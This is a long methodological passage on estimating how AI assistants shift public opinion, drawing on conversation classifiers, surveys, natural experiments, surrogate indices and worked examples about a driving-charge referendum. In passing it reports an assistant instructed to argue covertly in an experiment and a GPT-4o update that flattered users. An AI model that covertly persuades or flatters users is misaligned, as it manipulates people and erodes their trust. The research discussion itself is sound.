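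Providers use language models to read conversations because there are millions of them, too many for staff to read, and users wouldn't want staff to read them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used this approach on 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several written scales and summarised each relevant conversation. Software then grouped similar summaries, so the researchers could read a description of each group without seeing anyone's messages.

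Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed moral judgments or important personal decisions to the AI. They found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They found moderate or severe risks of any kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software. These rates cover only harmful kinds of influence, so a true remark that changes someone's mind about a driving charge would not count.

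The researchers checked the classifier by comparing its ratings with human ones, and the two were within one level of each other more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rating of "moderate" passes whether the human chose "mild", "moderate" or "severe".

Rare topics make classification errors more serious. Suppose 500 of 100,000 conversations are political, and a classifier catches 92% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It finds 460 real cases and 995 false ones, so politics seems to make up 1.5% of conversations when the true share is 0.5%. If researchers know both error rates, they can correct the result:

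true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate),

which here is (0.01455 − 0.01) / (0.92 − 0.01) = 0.005. But they need to know the false alarm rate very precisely. If it is actually 1.2% and they use 1%, the corrected share comes out at 0.7%. Zu's classifier did catch 92% of the political messages in a hand-coded sample, and 77% of those it flagged were political. The 3.9% may therefore be somewhat too high even by Zu's own broad definition.

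### Why a transcript doesn't show a changed mind

A perfect classifier would still measure only exposure. Only 8.2% of the political conversations in WildChat contain an explicit opinion from the user, so in the rest an analyst doesn't know what the user thought at the start. Even a user who writes "you've convinced me" might have reached the same view without the assistant.

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that the danger had become real, such as regret or actions that someone had taken because of a false belief. They found such signs for false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following an assistant's advice may never come back to tell it. People who don't regret it, like Ruth, have even less reason to come back.

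Users' ratings can't make up for the missing evidence, because conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. A provider that relied on ratings would sometimes mistake harmful influence for good service.

Providers have started to release more detail. Anthropic (2026) now samples conversations often enough to show hourly patterns, labels what each conversation produced, and surveys people about how AI affects their work. In a pilot, Anthropic also analyzed private chats for outside researchers at Stanford and Oxford, using about 250,000 Claude conversations for each team. This lets outsiders choose the questions, but the results still describe conversations rather than their effects on public opinion.

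### How many people say they use assistants for politics

Surveys can count people instead of conversations, and they cover every assistant at once. The main figure for the 2026 US midterms is that 8% of US adults told Pew Research Center in mid-October that they were using chatbots for information about the elections (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). Pew had asked about news in February (Pew Research Center, 2026), and *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* covers its earlier survey from August 2025. Other pollsters asked about politics more generally (Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, 2026; *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). Luettgau and colleagues surveyed UK voters just after the 2024 general election.

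| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, October 2026 | They were using chatbots for information about the midterms | 8% of US adults |
| Pew, February 2026 | They use chatbots for getting news | 13% of US adults |
| Pew, August 2025 | They get news from chatbots at least rarely | 25% of US adults |
| Change Research, May 2026 | They planned to seek political information from chatbots | 15% of US registered voters |
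| Verasight, April 2026 | They did not say "never" when asked about using chatbots to inform themselves about politics | About 44% of US adults |
| Luettgau and colleagues, July 2024 | They had used chatbots for information relevant to their vote | Up to 13% of eligible UK voters |

The share of people who report using chatbots for news or politics depends heavily on the question. In the UK survey, 9% named chatbots when asked for their sources of political information, but up to 13% had used one to look into political issues. According to Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 1% of Americans turn first to a chatbot for breaking news.

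People who use an assistant for election information do not always ask it how to vote. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of these users looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, sought suggestions about how to choose a candidate. Using chatbots for election information was more common among adults under 50 (11%) than among older adults (4%).

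All of these surveys ask about deliberate use. About half of US adults use chatbots for some purpose, and a political fact can turn up in any of their conversations, as it did in Ruth's. The surveys can also miss people who read an AI summary above their search results and don't think of it as a chatbot.

Errors in the sample matter more for uncommon behaviour. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists fake respondents among pollsters' problems. If 3% of a survey's respondents are fake and half of them claim to use chatbots for politics, a true share of 8% becomes 9.3%. Pew selects its panel members at random, so fake respondents are less likely than in a survey that anyone can join online. But its cumulative response rate was 3%, and people who agree to answer surveys for years may be more interested in politics than people who don't.

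### Why people are poor witnesses to their own influence

Pollsters can also ask people whether an assistant influenced them. In the UK survey, people who had used chatbots for political information split almost evenly on whether doing so had affected their perspective, and 40% said it had affected their voting intentions. Of those, 79% said it had encouraged them to vote.

Using these answers to count the votes that chatbots changed would be a mistake, because someone who says that a chatbot influenced her is guessing what she would have done without it. She might have found the same facts through a search engine.

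People often get the causes of their own choices wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right far more often than the one on the far left, but they explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and almost all denied that position could have mattered. People can also fail to notice an assistant's influence. Most users of the slanted writing assistant in the earlier experiment did not notice that their views had moved.

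People can also overstate an assistant's influence. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes for Republicans unless they belong to the Make America Great Again movement. If ChatGPT then matched candidates to that rule, he might credit it with a vote he would have cast anyway. Rafael Batista, a researcher interviewed by NPR, suggests that people may also leave such conversations more confident in what they already leaned towards. An evaluator should count that added confidence as influence, though Johnson probably would not.

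People can still report fairly reliably that they had a long conversation about their ballot last week, and they can describe what they wanted from it. They are much worse at estimating what difference it made.

### When influence leaves a mark that can be counted

Assistants have visibly changed how people write. ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", much more often than people did. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched for such words in 15 million biomedical abstracts. They compared each word's frequency in 2024 with a projection from its trend before ChatGPT, a method borrowed from studies of excess deaths in pandemics. "Delves" was more than 25 times as common as projected.

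The excess also gives a minimum estimate of how many abstracts AI had worked on. Suppose 30% of abstracts would normally contain at least one word from a list of words that AI tends to overuse, but 43% do. Then AI must have added such a word to at least 13% of abstracts. The true share is higher if AI also edited abstracts without adding any word on the list. In the real data, the minimum for 2024 was 13.5%, and it reached 40% in some groups of papers.

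Words that ChatGPT favours have also become more common in speech. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found this increase in transcripts of academic talks on YouTube after ChatGPT's release, though some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had helped write. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) addressed this problem by using unscripted podcasts about science and technology. It found a moderate increase in AI-associated words but no consistent change in their synonyms, which suggests that the increase isn't due to podcasters discussing different subjects.

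These studies count a speaker who picked up "delve" from a colleague the same as one who picked it up from ChatGPT. Their totals therefore include spillovers without anyone having to trace them, an advantage that almost nothing else in this field has.

The method depends on features that opinions lack. The frequency of "delves" was low and steady for years, so its old trend was a good counterfactual and a 25-fold increase stands out. By contrast, assistants might raise support for a driving charge from 45% to 46% in a month when a bus strike, a new poster campaign and a mayor's interview each moved it by more. There is also no opinion that only an assistant would produce. People supported and opposed driving charges long before ChatGPT, so a yes vote does not show whether an assistant influenced it.

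Word counts show that people have adopted a style, but not that they have adopted a view. The signal can also weaken over time, because writers start avoiding words that are widely known as signs of AI, and newer models may use different words more often.

### Outages, bans and launches

Sometimes an event gives an assistant to some people and withholds it from others for reasons that have nothing to do with their opinions. Researchers can treat such an event as a natural experiment. They usually compare changes:

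effect = change among people whose access changed − change among people whose access didn't.

Suppose an assistant launches in one region a year before it launches in another. During that year, support for driving charges rises from 45 to 49 in the first region and from 46 to 48 in the second. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 4 − 2 = 2 points. This estimate is right only if support would have changed by the same amount in both regions without the assistant. Researchers can check whether support changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but that doesn't rule out the effect of a local event at the time of the launch, such as a new tram line opening in the first region. Few people in the second region must also have been using the assistant or hearing its arguments from friends in the first.

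Several studies have used interruptions in access to AI, but they measured outcomes other than public opinion. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in spring 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the work of software developers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around the ban also rose, so many Italians may have kept access. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, found that people traded fewer shares during ChatGPT outages.

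Coding and share trading suit this method because they happen every hour and computers record them. Changes in opinion are much harder to detect this way. Suppose, as before, that one user in twenty discusses the driving charge over eight weeks and that the conversation shifts each of those users' opinions by 7 points. A five-hour outage would prevent about one user in 5,400 from having that conversation, which would change average opinion by roughly 0.001 points. Some of those users would ask the next day. A four-week ban would prevent about half of the conversations, but even if nobody got around it, the effect would be under 0.2 points.

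Staggered launches are more promising because the difference in access can last for months or years. Facebook opened to one American college after another from 2004. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the opening dates with existing student health surveys and found that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health. A similar study of opinion would need the same regular survey in every place, starting well before the launch. It would also need assistants to arrive at different times in different places, but most people already have access to at least one. Late launches of one company's assistant can now show only the effect of adding it to those already available.

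Updates to a model change the assistant for people who already use it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users noticeably more, and withdrew it within days. Researchers could in principle compare how opinions changed before, during and after those days among ChatGPT users and users of other assistants. But nobody appears to have been surveying both groups at the time, and a few days is a very short period to study. Providers could make such studies possible by telling independent pollsters about updates in advance.

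A change in usage records after a model update doesn't prove that the update caused it. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common among those users had rated after May 2025, around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They don't attribute the increase to the new models, because different people may have started sending ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more. Without a group that kept the old model, they couldn't separate these explanations. For its pilot, Anthropic chose a period spanning a model release so that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, could compare usage before and after, but that comparison had the same limitation.

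Elections have served as natural experiments on how politics influences AI use. The political share of Claude conversations rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May 2026. Zu compared conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election. After the call, American users expressed more opinions, more emotion and more extreme positions in their political messages, while users elsewhere did not. Researchers who simply compare places with more and fewer political chats could therefore mistake the effects of political events for effects of AI.

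### The argument from elections and influence operations

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments, its effects would already be visible. Campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to AI and strong reasons to use it. Yet there was no sign of such effects in the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the ads had worked, they should have produced a late swing towards Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

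Democrats beat their polls by four points, which is reasonable evidence against very large effects from AI ads. If the ads had moved voters by anything like the 21 percentage points that one open conversation produced in the eight-week experiment, Republicans would almost certainly have beaten their polls. The result is very weak evidence against an effect of one point. If the ads moved the result one point towards Republicans, Democrats would have beaten their polls by five points without them. Nobody knows what the polling error would have been without the ads, so a four-point miss is compatible with an effect of one point, zero, or minus one.

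Ordinary polling errors make this method impractical for detecting a one-point effect. If the average error differs from one election to the next with an SD of 3 points, researchers can reliably detect only an effect of more than 8 points from a single election. Detecting a one-point effect would take about 71 elections, or more than 140 years with one national election every two years. Comparing many races within the same election doesn't solve the problem, because polls tend to miss in the same direction across races. Campaigns also choose where to spend their money, so if a party spends most in the races it fears losing, its ads will look ineffective even if they work.

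Comparing polls with the election result would also miss most of a successful campaign's effect. A voter who changes her mind in September tells pollsters her new preference in October, so the polls and the result agree. Only persuasion after the last polls creates a gap between them. If a one-point effect built up evenly over the eight weeks before the vote and the last polls took place a week before it, the gap would be about an eighth of a point.

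AI-generated ads are a poor test of conversational persuasion because people scroll past them as they do other ads. Without AI, campaigns would have spent much of the $187 million on ads made by people, so the relevant effect is how much more persuasive the AI versions were. That difference could be close to zero even if political advertising works.

Tadepalli's other main evidence comes from covert influence operations. OpenAI's first report on such operations described five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many replied to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

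These operations seem to have failed because hardly anyone read the posts. This and the low response rates to campaign chatbots support Tadepalli's view that attention is the main obstacle. The record is incomplete, though, since OpenAI can describe only the operations it detected. Self-reports of AI persuasion online are also limited, because people may not notice the arguments that work on them.

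Tadepalli limits the argument to political and social media persuasion, and it would be wrong to extend it to ordinary assistants. A fake account has to find an audience and win its trust, whereas Ruth went to the assistant herself. Influence from an assistant could also build up over years across supporters of every party. It would then show up equally in polls and election results, so the polls could be accurate even while assistants were slowly shifting the whole electorate.

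## Combining the evidence into one estimate

An evaluator who wants one number for a whole population has to combine evidence from experiments, usage records and surveys. Advertisers have a similar problem, because they can run experiments for some campaigns but need estimates for all of them.

### Predicting the effect of campaigns that had no experiment

In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026) develop a method they first circulated in 2023. PIE compares campaigns, whereas their earlier work compared users who saw an ad with users who didn't. The method fits a model to campaigns that had experiments, relating the measured effect to data the platform has on every campaign, such as budget, industry, the share of people who saw the ad and the number of last-click sales. It then uses the model to predict the effect of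 campaigns that had no experiment.

Last-click sales can help predict an ad's effect even though they are a bad measure of it. In the earlier example, last-click attribution credited the shop's ad with 250 sales when the ad had caused 40. If the shop's other experiments show the same ratio, 0.16, we would predict that a new campaign with 300 last-click sales and no holdout group caused 48 extra sales. In the Meta data, ads had caused about 69% of last-click conversions on average but only about half of those in travel, and the full model estimates such differences from the data.

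In the 2023 version, the typical error was 48% of the average effect for early steps such as page views, 42% for middle steps and 62% for purchases. The slides *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE)* (Zettelmeyer, Gordon and Moakler, 2024) give slightly different figures and compare them with the alternatives.

| Method | Typical error, as a percentage of the average effect |
|---|---|
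| PIE | 42% to 68%, depending on the outcome |
| Last click within seven days | 118% to 308% |
| Matching | 333% to 1,306% |
| Double machine learning | 1,035% to 10,258% |

Double machine learning looks worse than matching here, although its median error was smaller in the earlier study. A few very large errors probably explain the difference, because the measure in the table squares each error before averaging.

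An error of about 50% is still large, but it may not change what an advertiser does. Suppose a manager repeats any campaign that produces enough extra sales per dollar. In the 2023 version, PIE led to a different decision from the experiment in 6% of cases for early steps and 7% for middle steps. The 2026 version puts disagreement at 8% to 12%, compared with 12% to 20% for last-click attribution. (Gordon and Zettelmeyer now also work for Amazon, which uses a version of the method.)

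### What the same method would need for AI assistants

For AI, each row of the data would describe one randomized comparison of an assistant, on one topic and in one country, and record the measured effect on opinion in everyday use. The other columns would hold measures a provider can get without a field experiment, such as the share of users who raise the topic, how slanted the answers are, and how far an assigned conversation shifts people's opinions.

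No such collection is publicly available. The assigned-conversation experiments cover hundreds of issues and many AI models, but they could fill only one of the columns. Their effects differ by topic and by AI model, which suggests that a prediction model would have patterns to learn. For example, Chen and colleagues found that Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven they tested and Grok the least.

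Predictions are much more accurate when the model has more experiments to learn from. Gordon and colleagues measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² was 0.37 with 50 experimental results, 0.72 with 400, and 0.88 with all 2,226. The results were also precise, because the median experiment included 7.4 million users. Detecting an opinion effect as small as 0.034 SD takes 6,800 people per group, so 400 two-group experiments would need about 5.4 million people. A model can learn from noisier experiments by giving them less weight, but then it needs more of them.

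The experiments would also go out of date. When Gordon and colleagues used campaigns from 2019 to predict campaigns from 2020, R² fell from 0.81 to 0.60, although all the campaigns came from one four-month period. Christmas shopping may explain some of the drop. Still, a provider may replace its model within months, and each new version could change how usage relates to influence.

With one field experiment, an evaluator can calculate only one conversion factor, the effect of covert influence in everyday use divided by the effect of one open conversation. In the eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, it was 0.034/0.36, or about 9%. Applying that factor to a topic on which an open conversation moves people by 10 points predicts that everyday use would move them by 0.9 points. But the uncertainty range calculated earlier for the 0.034 SD effect, −0.03 to 0.09 SD, means that the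 true factor could be anywhere from −8% to 25%, and there is no evidence that it applies to other topics.

### Multiplying the parts

Until more experiments exist, an evaluator can build the estimate from separate factors:

effect on average opinion = share of adults who use an assistant × average effect per user over a stated period × share of that effect left on the day of interest × multiplier for spread to others.

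Suppose half of adults use an assistant, and eight weeks of use moves each user by an average of 1 point towards the driving charge on the 100-point scale. The referendum takes place at the end of the eight weeks, so the third factor is 1. If the multiplier is between 1 and 3, the estimate runs from

0.5 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 points

to

0.5 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 1.5 points.

All of these numbers are assumptions. Surveys support the first, at least for the United States. The assumed effect of 1 point is close to the eight-week result of 0.85 points, but an ordinary assistant that hasn't been instructed to argue covertly may well have a smaller effect. The calculation also assumes that every assistant leans the same way.

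The multiplier is the total effect divided by the direct effect. In Ruth's family it was 4.5/1.75, or about 2.6, but nobody has measured it for a real assistant. A range from 1 to 3 excludes any net backlash, such as in the earlier example where non-users resented hearing the arguments. The direct effect there was 2 points and the total effect was −1, so the multiplier was −0.5.

If the assistant stops leaning when the eight weeks end and the vote takes place a month later, some of the effect will fade. If 40% remains, roughly as in the 707-issue study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the estimate falls to between 0.2 and 0.6 points. In the first tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57% of the effect remained after five weeks when measured as the average of three immigration questions (0.206 of 0.363 scale points), but less than 40% remained on the yes-or-no version of the tuition question.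 OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an effect on party preference of only 0.8% one week after a conversation. It gives the immediate effect only relative to the effect of human conversations, so the share that lasted is unclear. These figures all come from single conversations, and an opinion formed over eight weeks might fade more slowly.

### Counting exposure only once

The 1 point is an average over all users, including those who never mention the charge, so it already reflects how rarely the subject comes up. An evaluator who then multiplies it by the share of users who discuss the charge, one in twenty, gets 0.025 points instead of 0.5. Multiplying by the number of conversations per user makes the estimate too high, because the eight-week average already includes repeated conversations.

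It is fine to use the share who discuss the charge if the effect is also per person who discusses it. With one user in twenty, a seven-point conversation and 40% remaining, the average effect per user is

0.05 × 7 × 0.4 = 0.14 points.

This is a useful check on the 1-point figure. The two would match if 36% of users discussed the charge. They are consistent even without an exact match, because 0.14 is well within the uncertainty around the eight-week result.

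An evaluator can also count persistence and spread twice. Opinions measured at the end of eight weeks already reflect any fading during that time, so the evaluator should not subtract it again. If the effect comes from an experiment on whole towns, it already includes non-users and the influence that reaches them through users, so the evaluator should leave out both the share of users and the multiplier.

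### One provider, and leanings that cancel out

Suppose one provider serves 60% of assistant users and only its assistant leans towards the charge. The first factor becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the estimate is 0.3 to 0.9 points. For a provider with 20% of users, it is 0.1 to 0.3 points. Published market shares can be misleading here because many people use more than one assistant, and the estimate depends on which one they ask about public questions.

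If the remaining 40% of users have an assistant that leans equally far against the charge, most of the influence cancels out:

0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) × 1 = 0.1 points,

or 0.3 points with a multiplier of 3. Every user has still moved by a point on average. If supporters choose the assistant that favours the charge and opponents choose the other, the two sides move apart while the average barely changes.

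Evaluators shouldn't assume that different assistants' leanings cancel out. The six models in DeliberationBench had very similar effects on opinion, perhaps because companies train their models on similar text and in similar ways. Averaging over topics can also hide influence. If an assistant raises support for the driving charge by one point and lowers support for a housing plan by one point, its average effect is zero, but it could change the result of both votes.

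### Which factor matters most

To see where better evidence would help most, an evaluator can change one factor at a time. The table is for a vote held one month after the eight weeks end. The middle values are 0.5, 1 point, 0.4 and 2, which multiply to give an estimate of 0.4 points.

| Factor | Range tried | Resulting estimate, points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults who use an assistant | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
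| Average effect per user | −0.75 to 2.25 points | −0.3 to 0.9 |
| Share of the effect remaining | 0.25 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Multiplier for spread | 1 to 3 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The average effect per user contributes the most uncertainty by far. Its range comes from the eight-week experiment and includes zero, and if the effect is zero, the other factors don't matter. Another survey of how many people use ChatGPT would hardly improve the estimate. A field experiment with about 9,600 people per group, three times the eight-week experiment's whole sample, would measure the effect per user to within half a point. If it still found an effect of 1 point, the estimate would run from 0.2 to 0.6, the same range that uncertainty about the multiplier produces. After that, the evaluator would learn more from studying how the influence spreads than from enlarging the experiment.

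Setting every factor to an extreme at once gives a range from −0.7 to 2.2 points. That range is probably too wide if the errors are unrelated, since all four factors are unlikely to be extreme together. But the errors might be related. For example, users could be harder to persuade on topics they care about and also more likely to pass arguments on.

### Bounds instead of a single number

An evaluator who doesn't trust the middle values can use a provider's records to calculate the largest possible direct effect, without a persuasion experiment. Suppose the records show that 5% of users discussed the charge during the campaign. If half of adults use an assistant, those users are 2.5% of all adults. Even if those conversations turned every one of them from a no voter into a yes voter, the direct effect on the yes vote could not exceed 2.5 percentage points.

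Each further assumption tightens the bound. In the eight-week experiment, the open conversation changed answers to the yes-or-no question by 21 percentage points. If ordinary conversations change votes no more often than that, the limit on the direct effect falls to about 0.5 points. If each vote changed directly leads to at most two more changed votes, the total effect is at most about 1.5 points. Readers who reject an assumption can go back to the wider bound, whereas with a single estimate they can't easily tell how much depends on that assumption.

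However, the bound is only as accurate as the records. Ruth asked about her commute, so a classifier that looked for questions about the referendum might have missed her. If the true share was 10% of users, the first limit would be 5 points.

### Short-term answers in place of long-term ones

Most researchers cannot wait a year to see whether an opinion lasts, so they often use a short-term measure as a stand-in. The simplest method multiplies the short-term effect by a conversion factor, such as the persistence factor in the product above. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls this method an "autosurrogate".

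A surrogate index uses several short-term measures. Researchers take past data on people whose short-term and long-term outcomes they know, and train a model to predict the later outcome Y from the earlier measures S and background traits X. They then apply it to both groups of a new experiment:

long-term effect = average predicted Y in the treatment group − average predicted Y in the control group.

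*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three conditions for this to work. Assignment in the short experiment must be random, or as good as random given people's traits. Once researchers know S and X, also knowing who got the treatment must not help them predict Y. And the relationship between S and Y must be the same in the past data as in the experiment.

A rating taken straight after a conversation fails the second condition because some of the change it records will probably fade. Suppose that in past surveys, each extra point of support for the charge went with 0.8 percentage points more yes votes. Most people at 42 in those surveys had held that view for some time, whereas Ruth has only just moved there from 35. If 40% of her 7-point change lasts, the predicted increase in yes votes is 7 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 5.6 if all of it lasted. Asking people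 again a week later, and asking how sure they are, would make the rating a better stand-in for votes.

The index can also overestimate the long-term effect if something unrecorded affects both the short-term and the long-term outcome, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. It can even get the direction wrong, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. For example, a pushy assistant might get people to agree on the day but resent the charge afterwards.

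Companies have had some success with these methods. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared predictions with revenue over 18 months, and after the first month the estimated effects were indistinguishable from the real ones. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 tests at Netflix and concluded that the benefit of running more and faster tests outweighed the loss of reliability. These companies can check their predictions against records of what customers later do, but researchers studying votes would have to rely on what people say they did. Attitudes and signatures were also only weakly linked in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which is another reason for caution.

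### When "no effect found" is reassuring

A study that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. To interpret the result, readers need to know the largest effect the confidence interval allows and whether an effect of that size would matter.

Suppose 100,000 people vote on the driving charge and it loses by 50,500 to 49,500, a margin of one percentage point. If 501 people had switched from no to yes, it would have passed. The effect to rule out is half the margin, or about 0.5 percentage points of the vote. If half of the voters use an assistant and all assistants lean the same way, the smallest effect per user that could reverse the result depends on the multiplier. The last column gives the number of people an experiment needs for an 80% chance of ruling out that effect when the true effect is zero. It assumes that earlier answers explain half the variation in later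 ones.

| Multiplier for spread | Effect per user that could reverse the result | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percentage point | 19,600 |
| 2 | 0.5 percentage points | 78,400 |
| 3 | 0.33 percentage points | 176,400 |

An experiment with 1,000 people per group that finds an effect of exactly zero still cannot rule out an effect of about 3 percentage points per user. The midterm polls that Tadepalli cites are consistent with much larger effects.

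Comparing an assistant with ordinary campaigning also doesn't show whether its influence is large enough to matter. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which campaign advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. A real shift of that size would reverse any result with a margin below 1.4 points. In the paper's own experiment, models without instructions to persuade had no detectable effect. This null result is more useful because the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter, so readers can judge whether that threshold is low enough for the election they have in mind. The result comes from assigned conversations, though, so it doesn't cover months of use or influence that spreads to other people.

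The effect of 1 percentage point in the eight-week experiment is just enough to reverse the vote on the driving charge under the assumptions in the first row of the table. If the charge had lost by ten points instead of one, reversing the result would take an effect per user of 10 percentage points with no spread, 5 with a multiplier of 2, or 3.3 with a multiplier of 3. With about 1,050 people per group, the experiment's interval would extend to roughly 4 points, which would rule out the first two effects but not the third.
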